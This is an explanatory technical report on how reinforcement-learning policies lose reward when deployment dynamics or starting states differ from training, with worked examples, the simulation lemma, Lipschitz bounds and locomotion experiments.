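# Robustness of Learned Policies to Changed Dynamics and Starting States

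## Policies, environments and the two changes at issue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state or the history of what the program has observed. Engineers often train a policy in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another, and the two seldom match exactly. The real floor may be slicker than the simulated one, which changes the dynamics, or what happens after an action. Or a robot arm that began every practice run folded up may begin its real work half extended, which changes the starting state. After either change, the policy often earns less reward than it did in training. Researchers have studied both changes under several names, including distributional shift, generalization and sim-to-real transfer.

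### The model behind the terms

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the policy chooses an action $a$, and the environment gives a reward and moves to a next state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) writes the process as $(S, A, P, r, P_0)$, where $S$ and $A$ are the sets of possible states and actions and $r$ is the reward function. This report concerns changes to the other two items, $P$ and $P_0$. The transition dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. The initial-state distribution, $P_0(s)$, gives the probability that an episode (one run from start to finish) begins in state $s$.

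The return of an episode is its total reward, $R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less when it is smaller. Chance enters through both $P_0$ and $P$, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes, and the quantity of interest is the average over all of them, the expected return $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return when the policy starts from state $s$ in particular. The two fit together simply:

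$$J(\pi) = \sum_s P_0(s)\, V^{\pi}(s).$$

The deployment environment has dynamics $P'$ and starting-state distribution $P_0'$. If only the starting states change, so that $P_0' \neq P_0$, a fixed policy keeps the same value function, and the sum weights its entries differently. If the dynamics change, so that $P'(s' \mid s, a) \neq P(s' \mid s, a)$ for some state and action, the value function can change too, even at states visited long before the altered one, because $V^{\pi}(s)$ includes later rewards.

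An altered transition can reduce a policy's performance only if the policy reaches it. For example, a bridge that has become dangerous does not harm a policy that never crosses bridges. The visitation distribution describes how often a policy encounters each state and action in a given environment, and it depends on $P_0$, $P$ and the policy.

### Intrinsic and external error

Suppose a developer runs $n$ training episodes, notes the average return, and later finds that the deployed policy earns something else. Wang and colleagues separate two causes that earlier work tended to mix. Let $R(s^i)$ be the return of the $i$-th training episode, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy, and $J$ and $J'$ its expected returns in the training and deployment environments. Then

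$$\left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(s^i) - J'(\hat\pi) \right| \;\le\; \underbrace{\left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(s^i) - J(\hat\pi) \right|}_{\text{intrinsic error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big| J(\hat\pi) - J'(\hat\pi) \Big|}_{\text{external error}}.$$

Intrinsic error comes from chance in which training episodes were sampled. It corresponds to ordinary overfitting and would exist even if the developer deployed the policy in its training environment. External error comes from a change in the environment. The relation is an inequality because the two errors can partly cancel, as when an unlucky batch of training episodes makes a policy's performance look worse than it is and the policy is then deployed in a harder environment.

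More training episodes shrink the intrinsic part. For a fixed policy whose returns span a range of width $c$, the average return over $n$ training episodes lies within $c\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true expectation with probability at least $1-\delta$. With returns between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.136 for 100 episodes and 0.014 for 10,000. For a learned policy, the bound must hold for every candidate policy at once, because the learner picked the policy partly for doing well on the same episodes. With a finite number of candidates $|\Pi|$, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes $2|\Pi|$, which for two candidates raises 0.136 to only 0.148. With neural networks, there are infinitely many candidates, and Wang and colleagues derive bounds for this case that assume smooth environments and policies.

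The external error does not depend on $n$, because both of its parts are exact expectations. Unlimited training episodes would determine $P$ and $P_0$ exactly but provide no information about $P'$ and $P_0'$. This matters most for simulators, which *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) notes can supply essentially unlimited data. A developer using one can therefore make the intrinsic error negligible without reducing the external error.

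The line between intrinsic and external gaps is less clear in practice than in the formula. When experimenters draw starting states at random and then split them into a training set and a test set, Wang and colleagues count the resulting gap as intrinsic, because the test states are new but come from the same $P_0$. They count the gap in Karl Cobbe and colleagues' experiments as mostly external. In those experiments, the policy trains on a limited number of game levels and is tested on others, although the difficulty settings of all the levels come from one distribution. This second classification is debatable, because if the level is part of the starting state, the training levels are just a small sample from $P_0$, and adding levels would shrink the gap.

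### A slippery ledge

In a small example, two paths lead to a goal. The short path is a ledge of five steps, each with a probability $p$ of slipping. A slip ends the episode with a return of 0, and reaching the goal by this path gives a return of 1. The long path is safe and always gives a return of 0.8. Without discounting, the expected return of the short path is $(1-p)^5$.

In training, $p = 0.01$. The short path is worth $0.99^5 = 0.951$, which is more than 0.8, so a competent learner takes it. In deployment, the ledge is wet and $p = 0.1$. The same policy is now worth $0.9^5 = 0.590$, so its external error is $0.951 - 0.590 = 0.361$. Its visitation distribution also shifts. The policy reaches the fifth step in 96% of training episodes but only 66% of deployment episodes.

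External error does not tell how badly the policy is doing for the environment it is now in. For that the comparison has to be with the best policy there. Deployment regret is

$$\max_{\pi} J'(\pi) - J'(\hat\pi),$$

and on the wet ledge it is $0.8 - 0.590 = 0.210$, because the best policy now takes the long path. The remaining 0.151 of the external error is the drop in what any policy could earn, from 0.951 to 0.8. No training method could have saved it.

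The choice between the paths should switch where $(1-p)^5 = 0.8$, at $p = 0.044$. Below that point, the dynamics can worsen without causing any regret. At $p = 0.03$ the short path is worth 0.859, an external error of 0.092, but it is still the right path. Regret can also occur without external error. A learner trained at $p = 0.1$ settles on the long path, which earns 0.8 both there and when deployed at $p = 0.01$. Its external error is therefore zero, but its regret is 0.151 because it still avoids a ledge that has become safe. A developer who watches only for falling returns would miss this regret.

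In the same example, the ledge is worth $(1-p)^k$ from a point $k$ steps short of the goal. If deployment episodes on the wet ledge began two steps from the goal, with the long path still open and still worth 0.8, the short path would be worth 0.81 and would again be slightly better. The loss from a change in $P$ can therefore depend on $P_0$, and a study that varies one while holding the other fixed may miss this dependence.

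Papers use "gap" for both measures. The generalisation gap in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is one policy's expected return on training conditions minus its return on test conditions, which has the form of external error. Chen and colleagues define the "sim-to-real gap" as the value of the best policy for the real world minus the real-world value of the learned one, which is deployment regret. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) uses the same formula. Both papers also use the phrase for the underlying mismatch between the simulator and the real world. Where no formula accompanies the phrase, the safest reading is its loose sense, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on the real system.

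### What else can change

Dynamics and starting states are two of five places where a shift can originate, according to Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They write one step of interaction as a joint probability over the state, the observation $o$ that the policy receives, the action, the next state and the reward, and then factor it:

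$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

The starting state has its own mechanism, separate from the transition dynamics, but only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state. Wibowo and colleagues built one change to the starting state and one to the dynamics for experiments in a small grid where an agent looks for a target.

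| Source of the shift | Factor | Change in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | $p(s_0)$ | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | Obstacles that stood still now move one cell per step |
| Observation mechanism | $p(o \mid s)$ | The agent's local view shifts by one cell along both axes |
| Reward mechanism | $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | Hitting an obstacle costs 1 instead of 10, the target pays 1 instead of 10, and each move costs 0.1 instead of 0.0001 |
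| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s, o)$ | The software rounds the network's outputs before choosing an action |

The last row concerns what executes a policy: numerical precision, pruning of the network, and the hardware. It does not cover learning. A policy that improves will visit new states and its data will change, but Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a shift because no mechanism outside the learned parameters has changed. For example, a learner on the dry ledge might try both paths at first and end up always taking the short one. This greatly changes its visitation distribution, but $P$ and $P_0$ stay the same.

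The exclusion differs from much existing usage. In offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset, "distributional shift" often means that the learned policy reaches situations the dataset hardly covers. This problem comes from missing data and can arise in an environment that never changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk from AI, likewise separates changed dynamics from new situations that a policy creates under fixed rules. It adds that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish failure. The ledge at $p = 0.03$ illustrates this last point.

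Which of the five rows a real change belongs in depends on what the state includes. Wibowo and colleagues treat a layout that is fixed when the episode begins as part of the initial state, and lighting that varies during the episode as part of the dynamics. Noise added to an action after the policy has chosen it also counts as part of the dynamics. By the same reasoning, if the state included the slip probability, set at the start of each episode, the wet ledge would be a change in $P_0$ rather than $P$, with the same loss of 0.361. The labels are still useful as long as researchers specify what their states contain.

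A well-known test from AI safety shows the ambiguity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) put robustness to distributional change on the field's agenda, proposing that a system trained on one distribution and deployed on another should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a small version of the problem, in which an agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge and is then tested with the bridge moved up or down by one cell. This is a change in dynamics if the state is defined as the agent's position alone, but only a change in starting state if it is defined as the whole grid, which is what the agents observed.

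Reaching the goal in that world gives a reward of 50, and each step subtracts 1. After a million training steps, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 on the shifted grid. In some runs the agent went straight at the lava, and in others it bumped into one wall for the whole episode. Leike and colleagues trained on a single layout because training on many would have made the test layout another member of the same family. They thought a policy could pass either by sensing the lava and steering around it or by staying as far from the lava as the training grid allows, in case something moves.

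Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later tested four language models from 2025 on a text version of the same grid, with no training on the task and no description of the goal. The models' average scores ranged from −54.67 to −6.54, against a maximum of roughly 40. GPT-5-mini walked around the lava to the goal in one episode, but in another it misjudged which column it was in and moved up into a lava tile. These scores are not external errors, because the models had no earlier return on the original layout from which to subtract them. A model that misreads its own column might well have failed on that layout too.

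## How changed transition probabilities turn into lost reward

On the wet ledge, raising the chance of slipping at each step by 0.09 cut the short path's expected return by 0.361. An exact formula connects these two numbers, and it holds for any fixed policy and any change in the dynamics. It needs information that nobody has before deployment, so theorists usually work with cruder inequalities that require less information. The best known of these is the simulation lemma. The strength of the guarantee such an inequality gives depends heavily on the kind of environment.

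### An exact account of the difference

Take a fixed policy $\pi$ and suppose that only the dynamics change, from $P$ to $P'$. Let $V$ be the policy's value function in the training environment and $V'$ its value function in deployment. In both, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The immediate reward is the same in the two environments, so it cancels on subtraction:

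$$V'(s) - V(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[ \sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s,a)\, V'(s') - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

The two sums differ in both their probabilities and their values. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, separate the two differences by adding and subtracting a hybrid sum, which pairs one environment's probabilities with the other's values. With deployment probabilities and training values in the hybrid, the result is

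$$V'(s) - V(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[ \sum_{s'} (P' - P)(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[ \sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s,a)\, \big(V'(s') - V(s')\big) \Big].$$

The term with $P' - P$ isolates the effect of the new dynamics at the current step. The other term is the original difference again, but one step later, at a state the policy reaches under $P'$. Splitting that difference in the same way, and then the next one, pushes the leftover further into the future until discounting or the end of the episode removes it. Averaging over starting states then gives

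$$J'(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s_t, a_t) \sim P'}\Big[ \sum_{s'} \big(P'(s' \mid s_t,a_t) - P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\big)\, V(s') \Big].$$

To calculate the lost reward, we follow the policy through the deployment environment. At each step, we measure how much probability has moved from some next states to others, and use the training value function to value that change.

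On the ledge, the policy reaches step $i$ of the wet path with probability $0.9^{\,i-1}$. At that step, 0.09 of probability has moved from the next position, which was worth $0.99^{\,5-i}$ in training, to a fall, which is worth nothing. The losses from the five steps are 0.086, 0.079, 0.071, 0.065 and 0.059, and their unrounded values add up to 0.361.

Swapping the two environments gives another exact version of the identity, which uses visits from training and values from deployment. *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) states an identity of this kind. The total is again 0.361, but the contributions now run in the opposite order, from 0.059 at the first step to 0.086 at the last. The identity therefore determines the total loss but not how much of it belongs to each step. Neither list helps an engineer choose which step to dry, because drying any single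 step raises the return from 0.590 to 0.650.

A term in the sum is zero if the policy never takes that action in that state, or if the probability moves between next states of equal value. If a slip dropped the walker onto a second ledge, just as slippery and just as far from the goal, the chance of slipping could rise from 0 to 1 without affecting the return. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that every policy can have the same value under two sets of dynamics even when the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the room badly but values every policy correctly, and they propose taking this into account when fitting simulators.

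However, Zhu and colleagues also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics can change which action looks best. In the ledge example, this happens near $p = 0.044$. If $p$ goes from 0.043 to 0.045, the value of the short path falls from 0.803 to 0.794, below the long path's 0.8. A policy that keeps to the ledge then has a regret of only 0.006. A tiny change can reverse a choice only when the options were nearly tied, so one such mistake loses little reward, but a policy that made one at every step of a long episode could lose a lot.

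### The simulation lemma

The identity combines visits in one environment with values in the other, so anyone who wants to use it as a forecast has to estimate one of them. A bound avoids this by assuming the worst about both. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, is 0.09 at each step of the ledge. Moving that much probability can change the average of $V$ by at most 0.09 times the gap between the highest and lowest values. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between $P$ and $P'$ at any state and action. Each bracket in the identity is then at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the discounts $\gamma^{t+1}$ add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so

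$$|J'(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The denominator is squared because one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of steps at which the dynamics can go wrong, and the other comes from the future reward at stake at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, both are about 100. For a 1% error in the dynamics, the bound on the loss is then 99 out of a maximum possible return of 100, and a slightly larger error makes the bound useless because it exceeds that maximum. In an undiscounted episode of $H$ steps, the same reasoning gives a bound of $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$, which also grows with the square of the horizon.

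Some versions of the lemma average over visited states, while others use the worst state. Rigter and colleagues use the average, so their version still shows that changes in states that are never visited do not reduce reward. Their constant is twice as large because they use a looser bound on how much the average of $V$ can change.

The original lemma, from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (2002), looks quite different because it specifies how accurate a model must be. Kearns and Singh were designing an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and builds a model of it from counts, and they needed to know how often the algorithm must visit a state before its model of that state is good enough to plan with. To predict the return over $T$ steps to within $\eta$, every individual transition probability and reward in the model must be within a constant times $(\eta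 / (N T G))^2$ of its true value, where $N$ is the number of states and $G$ is the largest possible $T$-step return.

Kearns and Singh's proof divides the possible paths into two groups. Paths that include a transition with probability below $\beta$ contribute little to the expected return because they seldom occur. On every other path, an error of $\alpha$ in each transition probability changes the probability of the whole path by a factor between $(1 - \alpha/\beta)^T$ and $(1 + \alpha/\beta)^T$. They set $\beta = \sqrt{\alpha}$ to keep both effects small, and this choice produces the square in the accuracy requirement. Later authors compared whole next-state distributions instead of single entries, which removed the number of states from the formula.

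### A walker can fall only once

A walker on the ledge can lose only one reward of 1, so the linear reasoning gives a loss of $5 \times 0.09 = 0.45$. This is too high because it counts the full 0.09 at every step, even for walkers who have already fallen. Over enough steps, the misplaced probability would add up to more than 1.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct this by tracking how much two distributions overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance. Each step under different dynamics preserves at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. On the ledge that is $0.91^5 = 0.624$, so the loss is at most $1 - 0.624 = 0.376$. The bound would be exact if walkers never slipped in training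 and slipped 9% of the time in deployment. The actual loss is a little smaller because some walkers already fell in training.

| Method, applied to the ledge | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Add 0.09 for each of the five steps | 0.450 |
| Add 0.09 times the chance of reaching each step in training | 0.441 |
| Compound the overlap over five steps | 0.376 |
| Add 0.09 times the chance of reaching each step when wet | 0.369 |
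| True loss | 0.361 |

Another approach compares entire episodes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives one form of the lemma that depends on the distance between the two distributions over trajectories. In the ledge example, that distance is also 0.361, so the bound is exact. But computing it requires the probability of every trajectory in both environments, which is more than the identity needs.

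For a discounted problem, Lobel and Parr apply the overlap argument to the reward at each step and add up the results. When the rewards themselves do not change, their bound is

$$|J'(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The paper's own formula has $\varepsilon_T/2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ because the distance it uses is twice as large. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.001, the compounding formula gives 9.0, close to the linear formula's 9.9. At an error of 0.01, they give 49.7 and 99. At 0.05, the compounding formula allows a loss of 83.2, while the linear one allows a loss of 495 from a return that cannot exceed 100. The linear formula is the first-order approximation to the compounding one, so it works well only when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1-\gamma$.

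No better bound is possible from $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ alone. Lobel and Parr prove this with an environment of two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives none. In one version the process stays in the rewarding state forever, and in the other it moves to the zero-reward state with probability $\varepsilon$ per step and never returns. The difference in value between the two versions equals the bound. The chance of leaving has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$. Even this tight bound therefore overestimates the loss in most environments, since it has to cover one in which every error is permanent and eliminates all later reward.

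All of this concerns the external error of one policy. Deployment regret needs one more step. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for the training environment and $\pi^*$ the best for deployment. Then

$$J'(\pi^*) - J'(\hat\pi) = \big[J'(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\hat\pi) - J'(\hat\pi)\big] - \big[J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*)\big].$$

The last bracket is the advantage that $\hat\pi$ had in training. It cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves an upper bound, and regret is at most twice the simulation lemma's bound for a single policy. On the wet ledge the three brackets are 0, 0.361 and 0.151, so the regret is $0 + 0.361 - 0.151 = 0.210$.

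For the learner that trained on the wet ledge and keeps to the long path after the ledge has dried, the brackets are 0.361, 0 and 0.210. All of its regret, 0.151, comes from improved returns on a path it never takes. This is why Rigter and colleagues' bound on regret includes errors in the states the best policy would visit as well as in those the learned policy visits.

### Bounds for continuous states

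Total variation distance ignores how far apart two states are. Suppose a simulated arm moves without any randomness and the real arm's motor is 1% weaker. Every next state is then slightly different, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the arm had fallen off its stand. For continuous control, theorists therefore prefer bounds based on how far the next states move.

These bounds assume that the value function is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that its values at two states never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the states. Each bracket in the identity is then at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) uses this distance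 to bound the loss when a policy optimized for one set of dynamics runs under another.

Wang and colleagues compare trajectories directly. They write the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a random number, and draw all the random numbers before the episode begins. They can then use the same draws in a training episode and a deployment episode, so any difference between the two comes from the environment.

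Suppose that the two episodes are at states a distance $d$ apart. After one step, the difference in state alone contributes at most $L_{t1} d$, where $L_{t1}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the transition function with respect to the state. The policy also chooses different actions, at most $L_{\pi 1} d$ apart, and these contribute up to $L_{t2} L_{\pi 1} d$, where $L_{t2}$ is the constant with respect to the action. The new distance is at most $\nu d$, with

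$$\nu = L_{t1} + L_{t2} L_{\pi 1}.$$

If deployment shifts every starting state by at most $\zeta$ and leaves the dynamics alone, the distance after $t$ steps is at most $\nu^t \zeta$. If it instead shifts every next state by at most $\zeta$, each step adds a new displacement while the old ones continue to grow or shrink, and the distance is at most $\zeta(1 + \nu + \dots + \nu^{t-1})$. Multiplying by the reward's own constant $L_r$ and adding up over an episode gives the two bounds:

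$$\text{changed start: } L_r \zeta \sum_{t=0}^{T} (\gamma\nu)^t, \qquad \text{changed transitions: } L_r \zeta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t \big(1 + \nu + \dots + \nu^{t-1}\big).$$

When $\nu$ is below 1, the policy and the environment together pull neighbouring trajectories towards each other. The effect of a different start fades, so its total effect stays bounded however long the episode lasts. A change in the transitions keeps pushing the trajectories apart, but the distance levels off at $\zeta/(1-\nu)$. When $\nu$ is above 1, both bounds grow exponentially with the length of the episode unless discounting outpaces the growth, which requires $\gamma\nu < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this means $\nu$ must be below about 1.01. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) had earlier found that a learned model's Lipschitz constant plays the same central role in how its prediction errors build up over several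 steps (*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*).

Wang and colleagues remark that the transition bound is the larger of the two whenever $\nu$ exceeds 1. The sums do not bear this out. With ten transitions, no discounting and $L_r\zeta = 1$, they come to:

| $\nu$ | Bound for a changed start | Bound for changed transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 11 | 55 |
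| 1.5 | 171 | 320 |
| 2 | 2,047 | 2,036 |
| 3 | 88,573 | 44,281 |

When $\nu < 2$, including values below 1, the transition bound is larger than the bound for a changed start in any undiscounted episode that lasts long enough. When $\nu \ge 2$, the bound for a changed start is larger at every episode length, because one early displacement grows to exceed all the later ones combined, just as $2^t$ always exceeds $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{t-1}$.

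Wang and colleagues' simulation shows a striking difference between changing the starting state and changing the transitions. The next state was a linear function of the state, action and noise, with randomly generated coefficients. The policy was a small neural network, and episodes lasted 128 steps without discounting. Wang and colleagues added a random vector of size $\zeta$ either to the starting state or to every transition and measured the gap between training and test returns.

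| Size of the shift, $\zeta$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with shifted starts | 0.481 | 0.477 | 0.659 | 0.532 |
| Gap with shifted transitions | 11 | 451 | 8,260 | 73,300 |

The gaps for shifted starts are about what the same kind of system produced with no shift, since intrinsic error alone gave gaps of 0.47 to 0.63 in Wang and colleagues' other runs. Even a shift of 1,000 had no clear effect. This fits poorly with an explanation based on $\nu$ above 1, because a large initial displacement that grew over 128 steps should have had an obvious effect. The pattern looks more like a system in which the effect of the starting state fades, while changed transitions do damage because they apply at every step. Wang and colleagues do not report $\nu$ for these runs, and as a worst-case constant it could exceed 1 even in a system that usually settles down. One family of random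 linear systems is weak evidence that starting states matter little in general, and experiments on trained controllers are a better test.

The same numbers give a minimum for how loose the transition bound is. The bound grows in proportion to $\zeta$ and must be at least 8,260 at $\zeta = 100$ to cover the gap measured there. At $\zeta = 1$ it must therefore be at least about 82, which is more than seven times the measured gap of 11.

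### Why the bounds cannot certify a neural policy

A bound seven times too high would be tolerable, but the bound that can be computed for a neural network is far worse, mostly because of $L_{\pi 1}$, the constant that describes how sharply the policy's actions respond to the state. A simple estimate of this constant is the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices. For the small networks in Wang and colleagues' experiments on smoothness, this product, adjusted for the scaling of the output layer, ranged from about 33,000 to 2.2 million. Even if the constant for the action's effect on the next state is only 1, the lowest of these figures makes $\nu^{128}$ larger than $10^{578}$. A network's true constant may be much smaller than the product of its norms, but it would have to be close to zero for $\nu$ to stay near 1 in an environment that does not itself bring trajectories closer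 together.

A certificate also needs a value for $\varepsilon$ or $\zeta$. Both are maxima over every state and action, including those the policy never encounters, and nobody can measure them without knowing the deployment dynamics in detail.

The smoothness bounds fail for a more basic reason in discrete environments, where the shift $\zeta$ need not shrink with the change in probability. In Wang and colleagues' form, the ledge example draws a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the walker falls if the number is below $p$. When $p$ rises from 0.01 to 0.1, any draw between those values turns a safe step into a fall. Because $\zeta$ must cover the worst draw, it equals the full distance between the next step and the ground, and would be just as large if $p$ had risen by only 0.001. Wang and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to discrete processes. Total variation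 handles these cases well, as the ledge example shows.

Both kinds of bound may be uninformative for robots that walk or grasp. A foot that clears a kerb by a millimetre and a foot that catches it begin in almost the same state and end in very different ones, so no useful Lipschitz constant exists. Simulators of these robots have continuous states and are often deterministic, in which case even a slight change in the dynamics makes the total variation distance 1.

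The value function may not be Lipschitz even when the reward and dynamics are. Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, construct an environment with a single action whose state, a number between 0 and 1, doubles at every step until it reaches 1. The reward is Lipschitz, and the dynamics are Lipschitz with constant $\nu = 2$. For $\gamma = 0.707$, one of the discount factors their example allows, the value of a state $x$ is $\sqrt{x}$, whose slope at 0 is infinite. Moving the start from 0 to 0.0001 raises the value from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times the size of the move. This happens because $\gamma\nu$ is 1.41, so the dynamics expand the difference between nearby states faster than discounting shrinks its effect.

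Trained policies can produce this kind of expansion. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven simulated control tasks and measured the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. A positive exponent implies that $\nu$ is above 1. The exponent was zero on every task with a controller that did nothing, but with trained policies it was positive for all three algorithms on all four tasks that involved a walking or running body. In one test of a walking policy, changing the initial angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees led to a visibly different motion after about 50 steps and a substantially different total reward. Young and Pugeault disturbed only the states, but changed dynamics would displace the state in this way at every step.

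However, diverging states do not always mean lost reward. Dreamer V3's policy for balancing a pole on a cart also had a positive exponent, and neighbouring trajectories separated. But their rewards converged, because the cart and pole kept moving within a region where every state gave a high reward. A bound based on $\nu$ would predict growing losses for that policy, but the exact identity would give a loss near zero because the probability moves between states of nearly equal value.

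## What happens when episodes start somewhere new

A change in starting states is simpler than a change in the dynamics, because it only reweights the values that the policy already has:

$$J'(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_s \big(P_0'(s) - P_0(s)\big)\, V(s).$$

Suppose a robot can start in two states, and its policy's average return is 1.0 from the first and 0.2 from the second. If 95% of training episodes begin in the first state, the expected return is $0.95 \times 1.0 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.96$. If deployment episodes are split evenly between the two, the expected return falls to 0.60, even though the policy does as well from each state as before.

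The loss is at most the total variation distance between the two start distributions times the gap between the highest and lowest values. In the example, this bound is $0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.36$, which equals the actual loss. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound has one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of the simulation lemma's two, because the starting state is sampled only once per episode.

The loss is also easier to forecast. If a simulator can begin an episode anywhere, its users can run the policy from each start, measure $V(s)$, and calculate the return for any mix of starts without deploying the policy. This requires a list of the starts that might occur, which people often lack.

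### Bad starts and bad policies

The formula does not explain why the second start is worth only 0.2. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that any policy could earn from state $s$. Deployment regret is then

$$\sum_s P_0'(s)\, \big[V^*(s) - V(s)\big].$$

If no policy could earn more than 0.2 from the second start, the regret is zero, and the start itself limits the return. If the best policy would earn 0.9 there, and 1.0 from the first start, the regret is $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. In training, the same weakness added only $0.05 \times 0.7 = 0.035$ to the regret, so fixing it would have raised the return very little.

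Regret can grow by at most a factor of $\max_s P_0'(s)/P_0(s)$, which here is $0.50/0.05 = 10$. For a start that never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite, so there is no guarantee. The policy may still do well there if its training episodes often passed through that state, as they would for a walker who starts halfway along the ledge.

Low values at new starts usually result from flaws in the policy, as theory suggests. Florensa, Held and colleagues note in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that an optimal policy for one start distribution is also optimal for any other that covers the same states. The best action in a state does not depend on how the episode got there, so a single policy that sees the full state can be optimal from every start. The dry and wet ledges, by contrast, need different policies. When a policy does badly from a start that a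 better one could handle, the cause is its training or the limits of its network.

### Simulated bodies in unfamiliar poses

Experimenters can separate a bad policy from a bad start by training a matched policy on the new starts and comparing the two. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) did this in *Learning to Locomote* with four simulated bodies that learn to move forward. By default, each episode begins with every joint angle between −0.1 and 0.1. Reda and colleagues instead drew each angle from a fraction $\kappa$ of the joint's full range, so at $\kappa = 1$ a joint could start at any angle it can reach. They trained with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and averaged ten runs.

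| Body and width of the new starts | Narrow policy, narrow starts | Narrow policy, new starts | Matched policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, $\kappa = 0.3$ | 2,459 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D, $\kappa = 1$ | 2,459 | 9.78 | 584.91 |
| Hopper, $\kappa = 0.3$ | 2,300 | 761 | 1,358 |
| Ant, $\kappa = 1$ | 3,422 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah, $\kappa = 1$ | 2,808 | 2,118 | 2,002 |

At $\kappa = 0.3$, the narrowly trained policy for the two-legged Walker2D loses 1,815 points. The matched policy recovers 1,715 of them, so at least 94% of the loss comes from the policy rather than the starts. At $\kappa = 1$, the loss is larger and the matched policy recovers only 23% of it. Some of the remainder must come from poses in which the body is already falling, but some may come from the difficulty of learning from such varied starts. A matched policy gives only a lower bound on the regret,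 because a better policy may exist. On HalfCheetah, for example, the narrow policy slightly outperforms the matched one.

Reda and colleagues attribute the small effect on Ant and HalfCheetah to static stability. These bodies settle safely after dropping to the ground, so many different starts soon lead to similar states. Neighbouring trajectories therefore converge, and the bound for a changed start stays small. This explanation fits HalfCheetah, and also Ant's training curves, which hardly depend on the width of the starts. It accounts less well for Ant's narrow policy, which gets about half the reward of the matched policy. Settling into a stable pose does not help much if the policy has never had to start moving from that pose.

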